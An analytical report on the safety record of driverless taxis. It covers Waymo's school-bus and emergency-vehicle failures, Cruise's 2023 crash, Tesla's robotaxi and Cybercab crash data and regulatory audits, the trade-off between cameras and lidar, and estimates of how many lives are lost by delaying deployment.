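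Even a successful repair takes time to prove. By the same reasoning that applies to fatal crashes, Waymo would have to drive 30 million miles without illegally passing a school bus to show with 95% confidence that its cars do so less than once every 10 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that would take seven and a half weeks of term time. Waymo declared its fixes sufficient less than three weeks after finishing the update, when its fleet was driving well under 4 million miles a week.

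### The child in Santa Monica

A safety driver might not have prevented the best-known injury in these cases. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles. It turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle, moved quickly between it and a large SUV, and crossed into the Waymo car's path.

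NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour. The limit was 25, though a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The car braked but hit the girl near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance employee called 911.

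Waymo said its car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour when it hit her, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6. If both braked equally hard, starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner would account for the difference in speed. Software could plausibly react that much sooner, but the comparison is Waymo's own, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision.

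Waymo's model also assumes that the person would have been driving at 17 miles per hour. Someone driving at 10 could have reacted a quarter of a second later than the software and still stopped in time. Many people would slow down that much beside a queue of parents dropping off children, but many would not. Even with fast reactions, Waymo's cars may not be cautious enough around schools. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

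### Blocked emergency vehicles

Driverless cars have been getting in the way of firefighters for years. In June 2023 San Francisco's fire chief said that Waymo and Cruise robotaxis were "not ready for prime time". She cited at least 39 reports that year of problems such as blocking a fire station's driveway or parking on a hose. Her department recorded another 31 incidents involving Waymo between April 2025 and June 2026, about two a month. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Austin got stuck while trying to make a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

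A person at the wheel could have prevented most of these obstructions by moving the car when a firefighter waved or shouted. Remote assistance is slower because someone first has to reach the company. The harm is also hard to measure. A patient may suffer if an ambulance arrives late, but crash statistics will not include the delay.

New California rules require robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and police can cite the company for a car's traffic violations, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The need for the citation rule was clear in Phoenix in 2024, when an officer stopped an empty Waymo car that had driven into oncoming traffic and, according to dispatch records, was "unable to issue citation to computer".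 In October 2026, California also passed a law allowing the state to fine robotaxi companies for obstructing emergency services.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a large power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Drivers must by law treat an intersection with dead lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo said its software does the same. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

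The problem was Waymo's staffing plan. In early 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough when cars need help rarely and at different times, but in a power cut hundreds can need it within minutes. If 350 cars requested help at once and each response took a minute, the last car would wait five minutes, and in that time many of the others would reach another traffic light that is out and need help again.

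Safety drivers would have prevented the backlog, because each would have handled only one car. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with more confidence. Only another large power cut would fully test that change.

### Cruise in October 2023

The worst injury caused by a driverless car's software involved Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

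A human driver would have had little time to avoid the first impact. But almost any driver would have known that a woman had just gone under the car, and would have kept the car still. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so this was another case of software following a reasonable rule in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

Cruise made things worse by leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and the California DMV said the company had not told it either. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The suspension covered both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Cruise recalled its cars to change how they behave after a collision, but it never carried the public without a driver again, so nobody found out whether the repair worked. General Motors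 stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

None of Waymo's failures described here caused an injury as serious as that one. Waymo also gave the dates and causes of its faults in recall reports, although the report it filed on December 10 does not include Austin's video of December 1. The DMV took away Cruise's right to run any driverless cars in California, but it has let Waymo continue on ordinary streets.

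### How much a person in the car would have helped

Safety drivers would probably have prevented most of the school bus violations and freeway incursions, and kept the cars out of the way of emergency vehicles. To that extent, critics are right that Waymo took avoidable risks. But few of these incidents hurt anyone, and safety drivers would have had to supervise millions of uneventful miles for each incident they prevented.

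The absence of injuries is only limited evidence that the risk was low. The Austin and Atlanta schools had documented 29 illegal passes by late January, with no collision mentioned in the accounts. If each pass had a one in ten chance of hitting a child, the chance of hitting no one in 29 passes would still be about one in twenty. The real risk is probably much lower, because the car's sensors and its ability to brake for pedestrians were still working, but the lack of collisions alone does not show that.

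Waymo could also stop driving in the conditions where a fault had appeared until it had good evidence that the fault was fixed, a middle option between running as usual and putting an employee in every car. It did this on freeways and, eventually, in floods, but refused to do so during school travel hours in Austin.

It is unclear whether Waymo was wrong to refuse. In the insurance institute's study, human drivers had about 1.2 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars did. If suspending service at those hours had moved 100,000 miles of driving to people, it would have added about 0.12 injury crashes. The Austin district counted four more illegal passes by late January. If each pass had about a 3% chance of injuring a child, the suspension would have prevented as many injury crashes as it caused, but nobody knows whether the chance was that high. Waymo might have done better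 to keep its cars off streets with school bus stops at those hours, which would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers.

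## Whether driver assistance can grow into driverless operation: Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has now removed the driver too. Its robotaxis run on a version of the software that its customers supervise, so they are the best test so far of whether driver assistance can grow into driverless operation, a route Waymo calls a false summit.

### From monitored cars to the Cybercab

Tesla opened its Austin service on June 22, 2025, with a safety monitor in every car. On January 22, 2026, it began running some cars without one. It extended driverless service to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, started carrying passengers in Austin on September 3 and in Dallas on November 19.

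A company can evidently turn driver assistance into driverless operation, but Tesla did not do it by relying on its customers' miles alone. Motorhead describes the robotaxi software as a modified version of FSD, and Tesla added monitors, remote staff and limited service areas, much as Waymo does in a new city. Waymo makes the narrower claim that only a system designed for driverless operation from the start can achieve it safely. Whether that claim holds up depends on the crash record.

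Tesla also removed its first monitors about four months before its customers reached Musk's threshold of 10 billion FSD miles. That threshold was a poor test, because the number of miles driven under supervision does not measure how often drivers have to correct the software.

### How the service compares with Waymo's

By mid-November Tesla's eight driverless areas covered about 1,620 square miles, not far short of Waymo's 1,890. But a large service area can have very few cars in it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cites crowdsourced figures from June that put the active fleet at three cars in Houston, seven in Dallas and roughly 16 in Austin.

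Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas when the Cybercab launched in September, and 1,958 on the state's register on December 4. It passed Waymo's total on that register in November, but its driverless mileage is still only roughly 1% to 3% of Waymo's.

Tesla keeps a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area because, unlike Waymo, it cannot legally offer paid driverless rides in California. The driver's presence is therefore not evidence that the software handles Bay Area streets less well than Austin's. But California collects the best ride figures of any state, and without a driverless Tesla service there, outsiders have less data to check the company's mileage against.

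### When remote staff drive the car

Waymo's remote assistants advise the car, while Tesla's can also steer it. Tesla told lawmakers that it allows remote driving below 10 miles per hour to move a car quickly out of a bad position, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

Waymo wrote to Senator Markey in February 2026 that it "has not used remote driving". According to Electrek, Waymo described one exception, in which specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said it had used this function only in training.

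Motorhead counts five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving a robotaxi remotely. In July 2025, an employee drove one up a kerb in Austin and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another employee hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May, a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston. Tesla did not mark two of the five crashes as remote driving in the field for that purpose, so readers can only learn this from the written descriptions.

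Companies do not file crash reports about remote takeovers that go well, so every takeover in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Five crashes would be alarming in 500 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over.

The crashes are better evidence that the cars get stuck. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control. Getting stuck does not by itself rule out Level 4. But an operator who sees the street through cameras and a mobile data link can easily miss something low or close to the car, which next time might be a person. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 was also moving slowly towards the kerb.

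### What the crash reports describe

For almost a year Tesla was the only company to black out the description of every robotaxi crash it reported to NHTSA, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially, but it released all 17 descriptions in May 2026.

Alvarez (2026) reproduces them in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. He classes eight as crashes caused by other road users, seven as contact by the car while the software was driving, and two as crashes caused by remote operators. The Tesla was stationary in six of the eight crashes caused by other road users. In the seven software cases, the cars hit two kerbs, a pole, a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch, a metal chain and a dog, which ran away. A safety monitor was aboard in all 17 crashes.

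These details undercut some of the early criticism. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* calls Tesla's first month in Austin "catastrophic" because the cars had three crashes in about 7,000 miles after Tesla removed the human backup, but every car still had a monitor. In two of the three July crashes an SUV ran into the back of the Tesla, and in the third a remote operator drove the car into the fence. Fortune (2026) estimated one crash every 57,000 miles up to mid-January, but many of those crashes were scrapes that a person would never report to the police. Tesla had made its record look worse than it was by keeping the crash descriptions secret.

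A Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain across a car park entrance in Austin in September 2025, and another did the same in Dallas eight months later. Tesla's large supply of driving data had evidently not fixed the problem. Lidar may not fix it either, since Waymo, which uses lidar, recalled its software in May 2025 because its cars could hit chains and gates.

By the end of September 2026, Tesla had also reported 24 crashes of cars with nobody supervising inside, according to Motorhead: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One sent someone to hospital, but even crashes filed as involving hospitalisation can be minor. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report from Dallas, filed as a minor injury with hospitalisation, in which the car drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour. A passenger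 later claimed to have sought medical care.

Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage, but his own figures suggest that the driverless cars' crash rate fell. They had nine crashes over perhaps half a million miles through the end of July, or about 18 per million miles. In August and September, they had 15 over roughly 1.5 million miles, or about ten per million. The numbers are too small to establish that safety improved, but they don't indicate that it got worse.

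The Cybercab's record is shorter still. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved test versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a person in charge. Most were trivial, such as a collision with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, but one happened at 53 miles per hour, and Tesla listed the injuries from that crash as "unknown".

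### What 3.3 million driverless miles can show

Tesla had reported 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October. Human drivers would have had about 13 police-reported crashes over that distance, at the rate of 4.06 per million miles given in the insurance institute's study of Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have had about four.

Chance alone could turn an expected 13 crashes into anything from about six to 21. If Tesla had only four, that would be good evidence that its cars crash less often than people do. A count of ten or 16 would not be enough to tell whether they crash more or less often. So Tesla has driven far enough to show an advantage as large as Waymo's, but not a modest one.

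Someone would first have to decide which of Tesla's crashes a person would have reported to the police, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, and that judgement could reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about eight police-reported crashes in the nearly 2 million miles to the end of September. If all 24 of Tesla's driverless crashes belong in the comparison, its rate is three times the human one. If only 17% do, the share for Waymo's driverless cars in the institute's study, Tesla had about four, and its rate is half the human one.

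Comparing all reported crashes avoids that judgement. Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 per million miles, while Waymo's had 7.4 in the institute's study. NHTSA had narrowed its reporting rule by the time Tesla removed its monitors, so the gap would probably be wider under the same rule. This is some evidence that Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's did, but it isn't conclusive, because with chance variation Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about seven to 17.

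A distance of 3.3 million miles is too short to give a useful estimate of the death rate. At the national rate, about 0.04 deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet with ten times that rate would still have a two in three chance of having none.

The human crash rate is also only a rough guide to what Tesla's cars should achieve. It comes from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and Tesla runs without a driver only in Austin. Depending on the city, human drivers would have between eight and 15 crashes in 3.3 million miles. The study left out freeways but included every hour of the day, whereas Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin stopped running at 11 p.m. until November, when the company moved all its driverless services to 24-hour operation. Late-night streets are generally more dangerous, so Tesla's early miles were probably easier than average.

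The distance driven is also uncertain. Motorhead reports nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, while Tesla reported 3.3 million in October. Either the fleet drove more than a million miles in a few weeks, which is possible for several hundred cars, or Tesla's figure includes some supervised driving.

### Cameras against lidar

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo regards lidar and radar as indispensable too. The sensors measure different things, as Miller and Waymo explain.

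| Sensor | How it works | What it is good at | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Records the light that reaches it | Colour, signs, traffic lights, telling objects apart | Glare, darkness, fog |
| Lidar | Sends out laser pulses and times their return | Exact distance and shape, by day or night | Heavy rain, snow, fog |
| Radar | Sends out radio waves and measures the echo | Speed and distance, even in fog or dust | Fine detail |

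Lidar measures distance directly. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if a pulse returns after half a millionth of a second, it has travelled 150 metres and the object is 75 metres away. A camera system has to estimate distance, for example by comparing images from two positions. The further away an object is, the less it shifts between the images. At twice the distance, the same small error in measuring that shift causes about four times the error in the estimate. Software can improve the estimate by using many frames and the usual sizes of objects, but Miller notes that it may need extra time when a stopped car comes into view over a hill.

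When one sensor fails, the others can partly replace it. If low sun blinds Waymo's cameras, lidar and radar can still track the car ahead, although neither can distinguish a red light from a green one. That may be enough for the car to reach the side of the road. Miller describes a Waymo car that found a place to pull over in dense San Francisco fog. A camera-only car in the same position has to stop with much less information about its surroundings.

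Camera failure matters much more in a robotaxi than in a customer's car. A driver using FSD can take over when the cameras fail, if the driver can see, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to use.

At a company event in 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and a collection of expensive, unnecessary parts. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, told the audience that they had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. He argued that people built roads for vision, and that lidar gives engineers a false sense of progress because the hard part is understanding the scene. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads that work, has stayed with cameras. His clip of FSD braking for a skidding car fits Karpathy's argument, because the exact distance to the other car would not have shown that it was out of control.

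The comparison with people proves that vision can be enough for a driver with a human brain, but not that it is enough for Tesla's current software or that human performance is the right target. Miller adds that people also hear sirens and feel the tires lose grip, and still crash often.

Waymo's evidence has a gap too, because it doesn't show that cameras alone would fail. In his ten lessons, Thirumalai cites more than 200 million driverless miles as proof that cameras aren't enough, but Waymo drove those miles with all three sensors, so they show only that the combination works. Waymo would need to compare the same software with and without lidar.

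More sensors also help only if the software uses them well. Miller cites two fatal Autopilot crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas drove into the sides of white lorries. He treats them as failures of vision, but both cars also had radar, which Tesla did not start removing from its cars until 2021. Waymo's failures with school buses and construction zones also came more from misinterpreting the scene than from failing to detect what was in it.

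Cost was once Tesla's best argument. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added about $2,000. Over five years at 54,000 miles a year, $100,000 comes to 37 cents a mile. Industry projections put a full set of sensors, including several lidars, at $2,000 to $3,000 by 2030, or about a cent a mile. The saving would then matter little to a robotaxi company, but it would matter more to Tesla's plan to turn its customers' existing cars into robotaxis, because those cars have no lidar.

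For a driverless car, Waymo has the better engineering argument, since a backup is most valuable when no person can provide one. How much safety the backup adds is still unknown. The two fleets also differ in software, maps and testing, so even a large gap in crash rates would not show how much of the difference was due to lidar.

### The audit of the Cybercab

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, as American carmakers do, although many of the standards assume a human driver. On September 3, 2026, the day the car began commercial service, NHTSA opened an audit of the evidence behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The audit will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

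A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 demands for information. Tesla must answer under oath and faces penalties of up to $139 million if it fails to answer fully and truthfully. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that drives itself. One obstacle to that argument is that the brake standard requires "a foot control". NHTSA also asked about mirrors, turn signals and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car.

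Tesla replied by the extended deadline of October 30. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the company's public response was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

The audit concerns equipment and the law, and Tesla may be right about the law. The outcome will not show how well the Cybercab drives. A brake pedal would do little good in a car with no driver. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting its standards for brake pedals, mirrors, wipers and lights, but that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

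Tesla had a more cautious option. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked NHTSA for approval and received it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla put its car into service first and now has to defend that decision.

### Speed in school zones

A second inquiry does concern the driving. On September 23 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three videos. The agency opened a review on October 9. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports in all, with no crashes or injuries.

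NHTSA still has to decide whether to grant the petition before it investigates further, and three videos are too few to show how common the behaviour is. If the allegation is true, the behaviour is dangerous, because a car travelling at 25 miles per hour in a 15-mile-per-hour zone has nearly three times the energy it would have at the limit and needs much more room to stop for a child. The fault should be simple to fix if the software can reliably tell when a school zone is active.

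### Whether Tesla is still the cautious party

Tesla has published much less of its safety evidence than Waymo has. Outsiders can read Waymo's criteria for removing the driver and check much of the result, though they cannot fully check the decision itself. Tesla has published no comparable account of how it decided that its robotaxis could run without monitors. It reports its driverless mileage mainly as occasional totals and does not disclose how often remote staff take over.

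Anecdotes fill some of the gap. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published in June, a former Tesla data labeler refused to ride in a robotaxi even for money. People hired to review the software's mistakes would naturally think poorly of it. Tesla could answer them with the results of its own tests, which it presumably has.

Tesla defends FSD on the grounds that an attentive person corrects its mistakes. That defence does not cover robotaxis with nobody supervising inside, so Tesla remains the more cautious company only where it still requires a driver. If it was reckless of Waymo to remove the driver in exchange for data and growth, it was also reckless of Tesla, which did so with less public evidence and without a second kind of sensor as backup.

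Tesla limited the harm a bad system could have done by starting with few cars and keeping monitors in them for seven months, but it is now expanding fast. Waymo took more than two years after opening its driverless service to the public to complete its first million driverless miles. Tesla reported 3.3 million within nine months of removing its first monitors, and its Texas fleet has more than quadrupled since early September. A rare but serious fault that did not appear in Tesla's first few million miles could now be in well over a thousand cars.

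## What waiting costs: the arithmetic of early deployment

Musk and other supporters of early release treat delay as a cost in lives. For a system already on the road, a short formula gives the size of that cost:

deaths prevented per year = miles driven per year × human death rate × fraction by which the system lowers that rate

If the system makes driving more dangerous, the last term is negative and the result is a number of extra deaths.

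### What the two systems save now

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), close to the 4 million a week the company reported in the spring. The weekly figure amounts to 208 million miles a year. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars cut the rate by 90%, they would save only about two lives a year.

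Tesla's customers drive much further, covering about 29 million miles a day on FSD by late April 2026, or 10.6 billion a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). The pace may have risen since. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 27.5 billion kilometres, about 17 billion miles, by November. If all of that was FSD, customers drove 7 billion miles in the six months after they passed 10 billion in May. The table uses the lower pace of 10.6 billion miles a year.

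| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per year | 208 million | 10.6 billion |
| Deaths at the national human rate | 2.5 | 127 |
| Assumed change in the death rate | 90% lower | 5% lower or higher |
| Lives per year | About 2 saved | About 6 saved or lost |

FSD would have to lower the death rate by only 1.8% to save as many lives as Waymo does with a 90% cut. A 1.8% increase would cancel out Waymo's saving.

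On matched roads, Teslas had 49% fewer major collisions with FSD than without it, but nobody knows how much of that difference FSD caused. If FSD caused all of it and reduced deaths by the same proportion, it would save about 60 lives a year. If the difference exists because drivers switch FSD on when driving is easy, it may save nobody. A small effect will not show up in death counts soon, because chance would typically move a yearly count of 127 deaths by about 11. Researchers would need about 1,600 expected deaths, or more than 12 years at this pace, to distinguish a 5% change from chance.

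Both baselines are probably too high. FSD runs in fairly new cars and mostly on highways, where fewer people die per mile. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a rider. If that holds elsewhere and each ride replaces a trip in someone's own car, Waymo's 208 million miles replace only about 108 million miles of human driving, and the saving falls to about one life a year.

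The benefit includes avoided injuries as well as avoided deaths. The same formula gives about 640 fewer injury crashes a year using Waymo's benchmark, or about 390 without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes. Neither figure accounts for empty miles.

The direct effect of Tesla's robotaxis on road deaths is close to zero. They reached 1 million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Even if all 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December were driverless, human drivers would have caused only about 0.12 deaths over that distance. The lives they save today therefore cannot justify much extra risk, so the case for removing the driver early depends on what much larger fleets might do later.

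### RAND's forecast

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, tried to estimate that later benefit in a report called *The Enemy of Good*. Their results are forecasts, because Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared three policies, which would allow the public to use automated vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Its model covered 500 scenarios for how the vehicles would be introduced, adopted and improved.

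Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. It saved more lives in nearly all scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

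A car that is 10% safer saves few lives while the fleet is small. The totals become large because early release lets the cars improve sooner and because many people eventually use them. The 500 scenarios show that the conclusion does not depend on one choice of numbers. Faster improvement from early use is an assumption built into the model, so the scenarios are not evidence for it.

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in its older cities, so by that measure they have already passed the 75% threshold. The choice between deploying early and waiting no longer applies there, but it still matters for freeways, snow and Tesla's robotaxis, where the evidence is thin.

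The 10% rule would also be hard to apply. If a fleet's true rate of police-reported crashes were 10% below the human rate in the insurance institute's study, it would have to drive about 100 million miles before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A fleet with a rate 75% lower would need only about 2 million. A small trial could therefore provide evidence of a large advantage, but a regulator who wanted to release cars at a 10% advantage would have to rely on the company's predictions.

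### A delay that moves the whole curve

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made a simpler argument in a 2018 essay on his blog, 4brad. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* assumes that driverless cars will spread along a fixed curve. They might start at 0.25% of their eventual number, double each year, and reach full scale in nine or ten years. Starting a year later would delay full scale by a year.

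Moving the whole curve back by a year costs one year of savings at full scale, because the small savings of the early years still happen, only later. So the cost is:

lives lost to delay = years of delay × lives saved per year at full scale

In Templeton's example, driverless cars eventually replace a trillion miles of human driving a year. Human drivers would kill 12,500 people over that distance, at one death per 80 million miles. The cars would kill 2,000, at one per 500 million. Each year of delay therefore means 10,500 more deaths. His overall estimate is 10,000 to 20,000 deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million worldwide.

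He then imagines an early car that kills someone every million miles, 80 times the human rate. It would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. By his figures, deploying it would still save lives overall if that brought full-scale use forward by more than about three and a half days.

Templeton favours "aggressive development with reasonable prudence" and does not recommend such a car. He wrote that sending cars out without safety drivers was very risky when well-funded companies could afford to employ the drivers. So his argument for speed is partly an argument for keeping safety drivers during development.

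His estimate that each day of delay leads to 30 to 80 American deaths is also far above the roughly 0.006 lives a day that Waymo saves today. Even the low end is about 5,000 times higher, because he treats a day of delay now as a day lost at full scale.

*Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* can cause similar confusion. Its title refers to deaths on roads worldwide, and no decision about Waymo this year could have prevented more than a tiny fraction of them. The essay concedes that the company is far from ready to operate everywhere, and that the depots and chargers for millions of robotaxis don't exist yet.

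### What sets the pace

Driverless cars have at times spread as fast as Templeton expected. California approved full driverless taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023. Passenger travel stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and reached nearly 5 million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's paid rides nationally rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later.

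But that growth began almost four years after Waymo's public launch in Phoenix, so the launch alone did not trigger it. Growth has also slowed. Hubbard found that California rides in September 2026 were 50% higher than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April.

How soon Waymo could save 1,000 lives a year depends heavily on how fast it grows. If its cars cut deaths per mile by 90%, they would have to drive about 93 billion miles a year, 445 times as far as they do now. Waymo would get there in under six years if its mileage tripled each year, and in 15 if it grew by 50% a year.

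Starting a year late puts a company a full year behind only if the starting date determines how fast it can expand. Money, cars and customers may matter more. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October to keep expanding. In California it drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second while its rides fell 3%, perhaps because the fleet had grown faster than demand. Regulators let it expand to 18 counties in August, but Waymo said it would do so gradually, so getting permission a few months earlier may have made little difference.

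A delay at one company also may not delay the whole industry, since a rival may take its customers. Human drivers may also become safer in the meantime. If emergency braking and better driver assistance cut their death rate by 30%, the yearly saving in Templeton's example would fall from 10,500 lives to 6,750. If FSD works as well as Tesla claims, waiting for driverless cars leads to fewer extra deaths.

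These points reduce his estimate but don't make it negligible. If a year's delay at the start pushed full-scale use back by just one month, his numbers would still imply about 875 additional deaths. His argument fails only if early deployment barely brings full-scale use forward, or if it sets the technology back.

### Which lessons need an empty driver's seat

A company can seemingly learn many of the lessons of driverless operation in safer ways, although supporters of early deployment also say that it can learn them only from driverless miles.

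Simulation can supply some of them. By October 2018, Waymo was simulating 10 million miles of driving a day and had almost reached 7 billion in total (Waymo, 2018). Its engineers could recreate an encounter from the road and then make it harder, a technique they called "fuzzing". For example, if a cyclist had swerved in front of a car, they could make the swerve later or sharper, so one real event can provide practice for many similar ones.

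Supervised driving can reveal situations that nobody imagined. Tesla tested FSD at 6,974 roundabouts on fixed routes in European cities and reported that the system passed 98.9% of the time. That leaves about 77 failures for engineers to study. Tesla says none of its route tests involved a safety-critical event. The company also counts emergency braking and harsh swerves, which are much more common than crashes and so give earlier warning of a fault.

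Most of Waymo's known failures would have shown up with a safety driver aboard.

| Failure | Could Waymo have found it without driverless operation? |
|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | Yes, when a safety driver had to brake |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Yes, in the same way |
| Driving into floodwater | Yes, by testing in heavy rain |
| A remote employee's wrong answer about a bus | Yes, by using remote assistance with a safety driver aboard |
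| Too many requests for help during a power cut | Partly, through simulations and drills |
| Blocking fire crews and ambulances | Partly, through exercises with emergency services |

A supervised fleet might have taken a while to find such faults. Judging by the 12 police citations, the school bus fault led to a violation about once every million miles. A hundred test cars, each driving as far as a normal Waymo car, would together encounter the fault about once every ten weeks. They would find it sooner if Waymo sent them past schools at the start and end of the school day.

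Driverless miles are hard to replace as proof of safety. They also show how passengers behave when they are alone and how many remote staff a large fleet needs. Waymo is therefore right that nothing fully replaces them. This is a reason to run a modest driverless fleet, but it doesn't determine how quickly a company should expand it.

Money is the more pressing reason to remove the driver. At the illustrative cost of $2 a mile used earlier, supervising all of Waymo's current driving would take around 7,000 full-time employees and cost about $416 million a year. That cost is roughly 5% of the Alphabet division's losses at their present rate, so Waymo could probably have paid for supervision for longer. At 93 billion miles a year, supervision would cost about $186 billion annually. Companies can afford safety drivers while they learn, but not at the scale where driverless cars would save thousands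 of lives.

### Whether the learning slows

Templeton expects each improvement to take more driving than the last. A car might become fairly competent after 100,000 miles, then need a million for the next step and 10 million for the one after that. This is because a fleet finds its common faults first. Waymo's fleet had passed 300 million miles by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). At that distance, a fault that appears once every billion miles will probably not have shown up. If Templeton's pattern holds, the next step would come at about 3 billion miles, which is 13 years away at the current pace.

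Waymo's injury record shows little sign that accumulating driverless miles has made its cars much safer. Its reported reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers was 80% over the first 7.1 million driverless miles and 82% over 271.3 million. The comparison isn't exact, because Waymo revised its benchmarks and expanded to new cities, and keeping the same advantage on harder streets would be an improvement.

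Other measures are mixed. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 201 collisions of any kind in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though they drove more miles. The collision rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published figures in this form. But the cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per thousand miles, the same as in the previous quarter.

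Waymo apparently had most of its safety advantage over human drivers early in its driverless record, after more than 20 million miles of mostly supervised driving and billions of simulated miles. This weakens the claim that the public must accept dangerous cars now to get safe ones later. It also supports expanding quickly once a car is safe, because delay then keeps people in more dangerous cars without making the safe ones much better.

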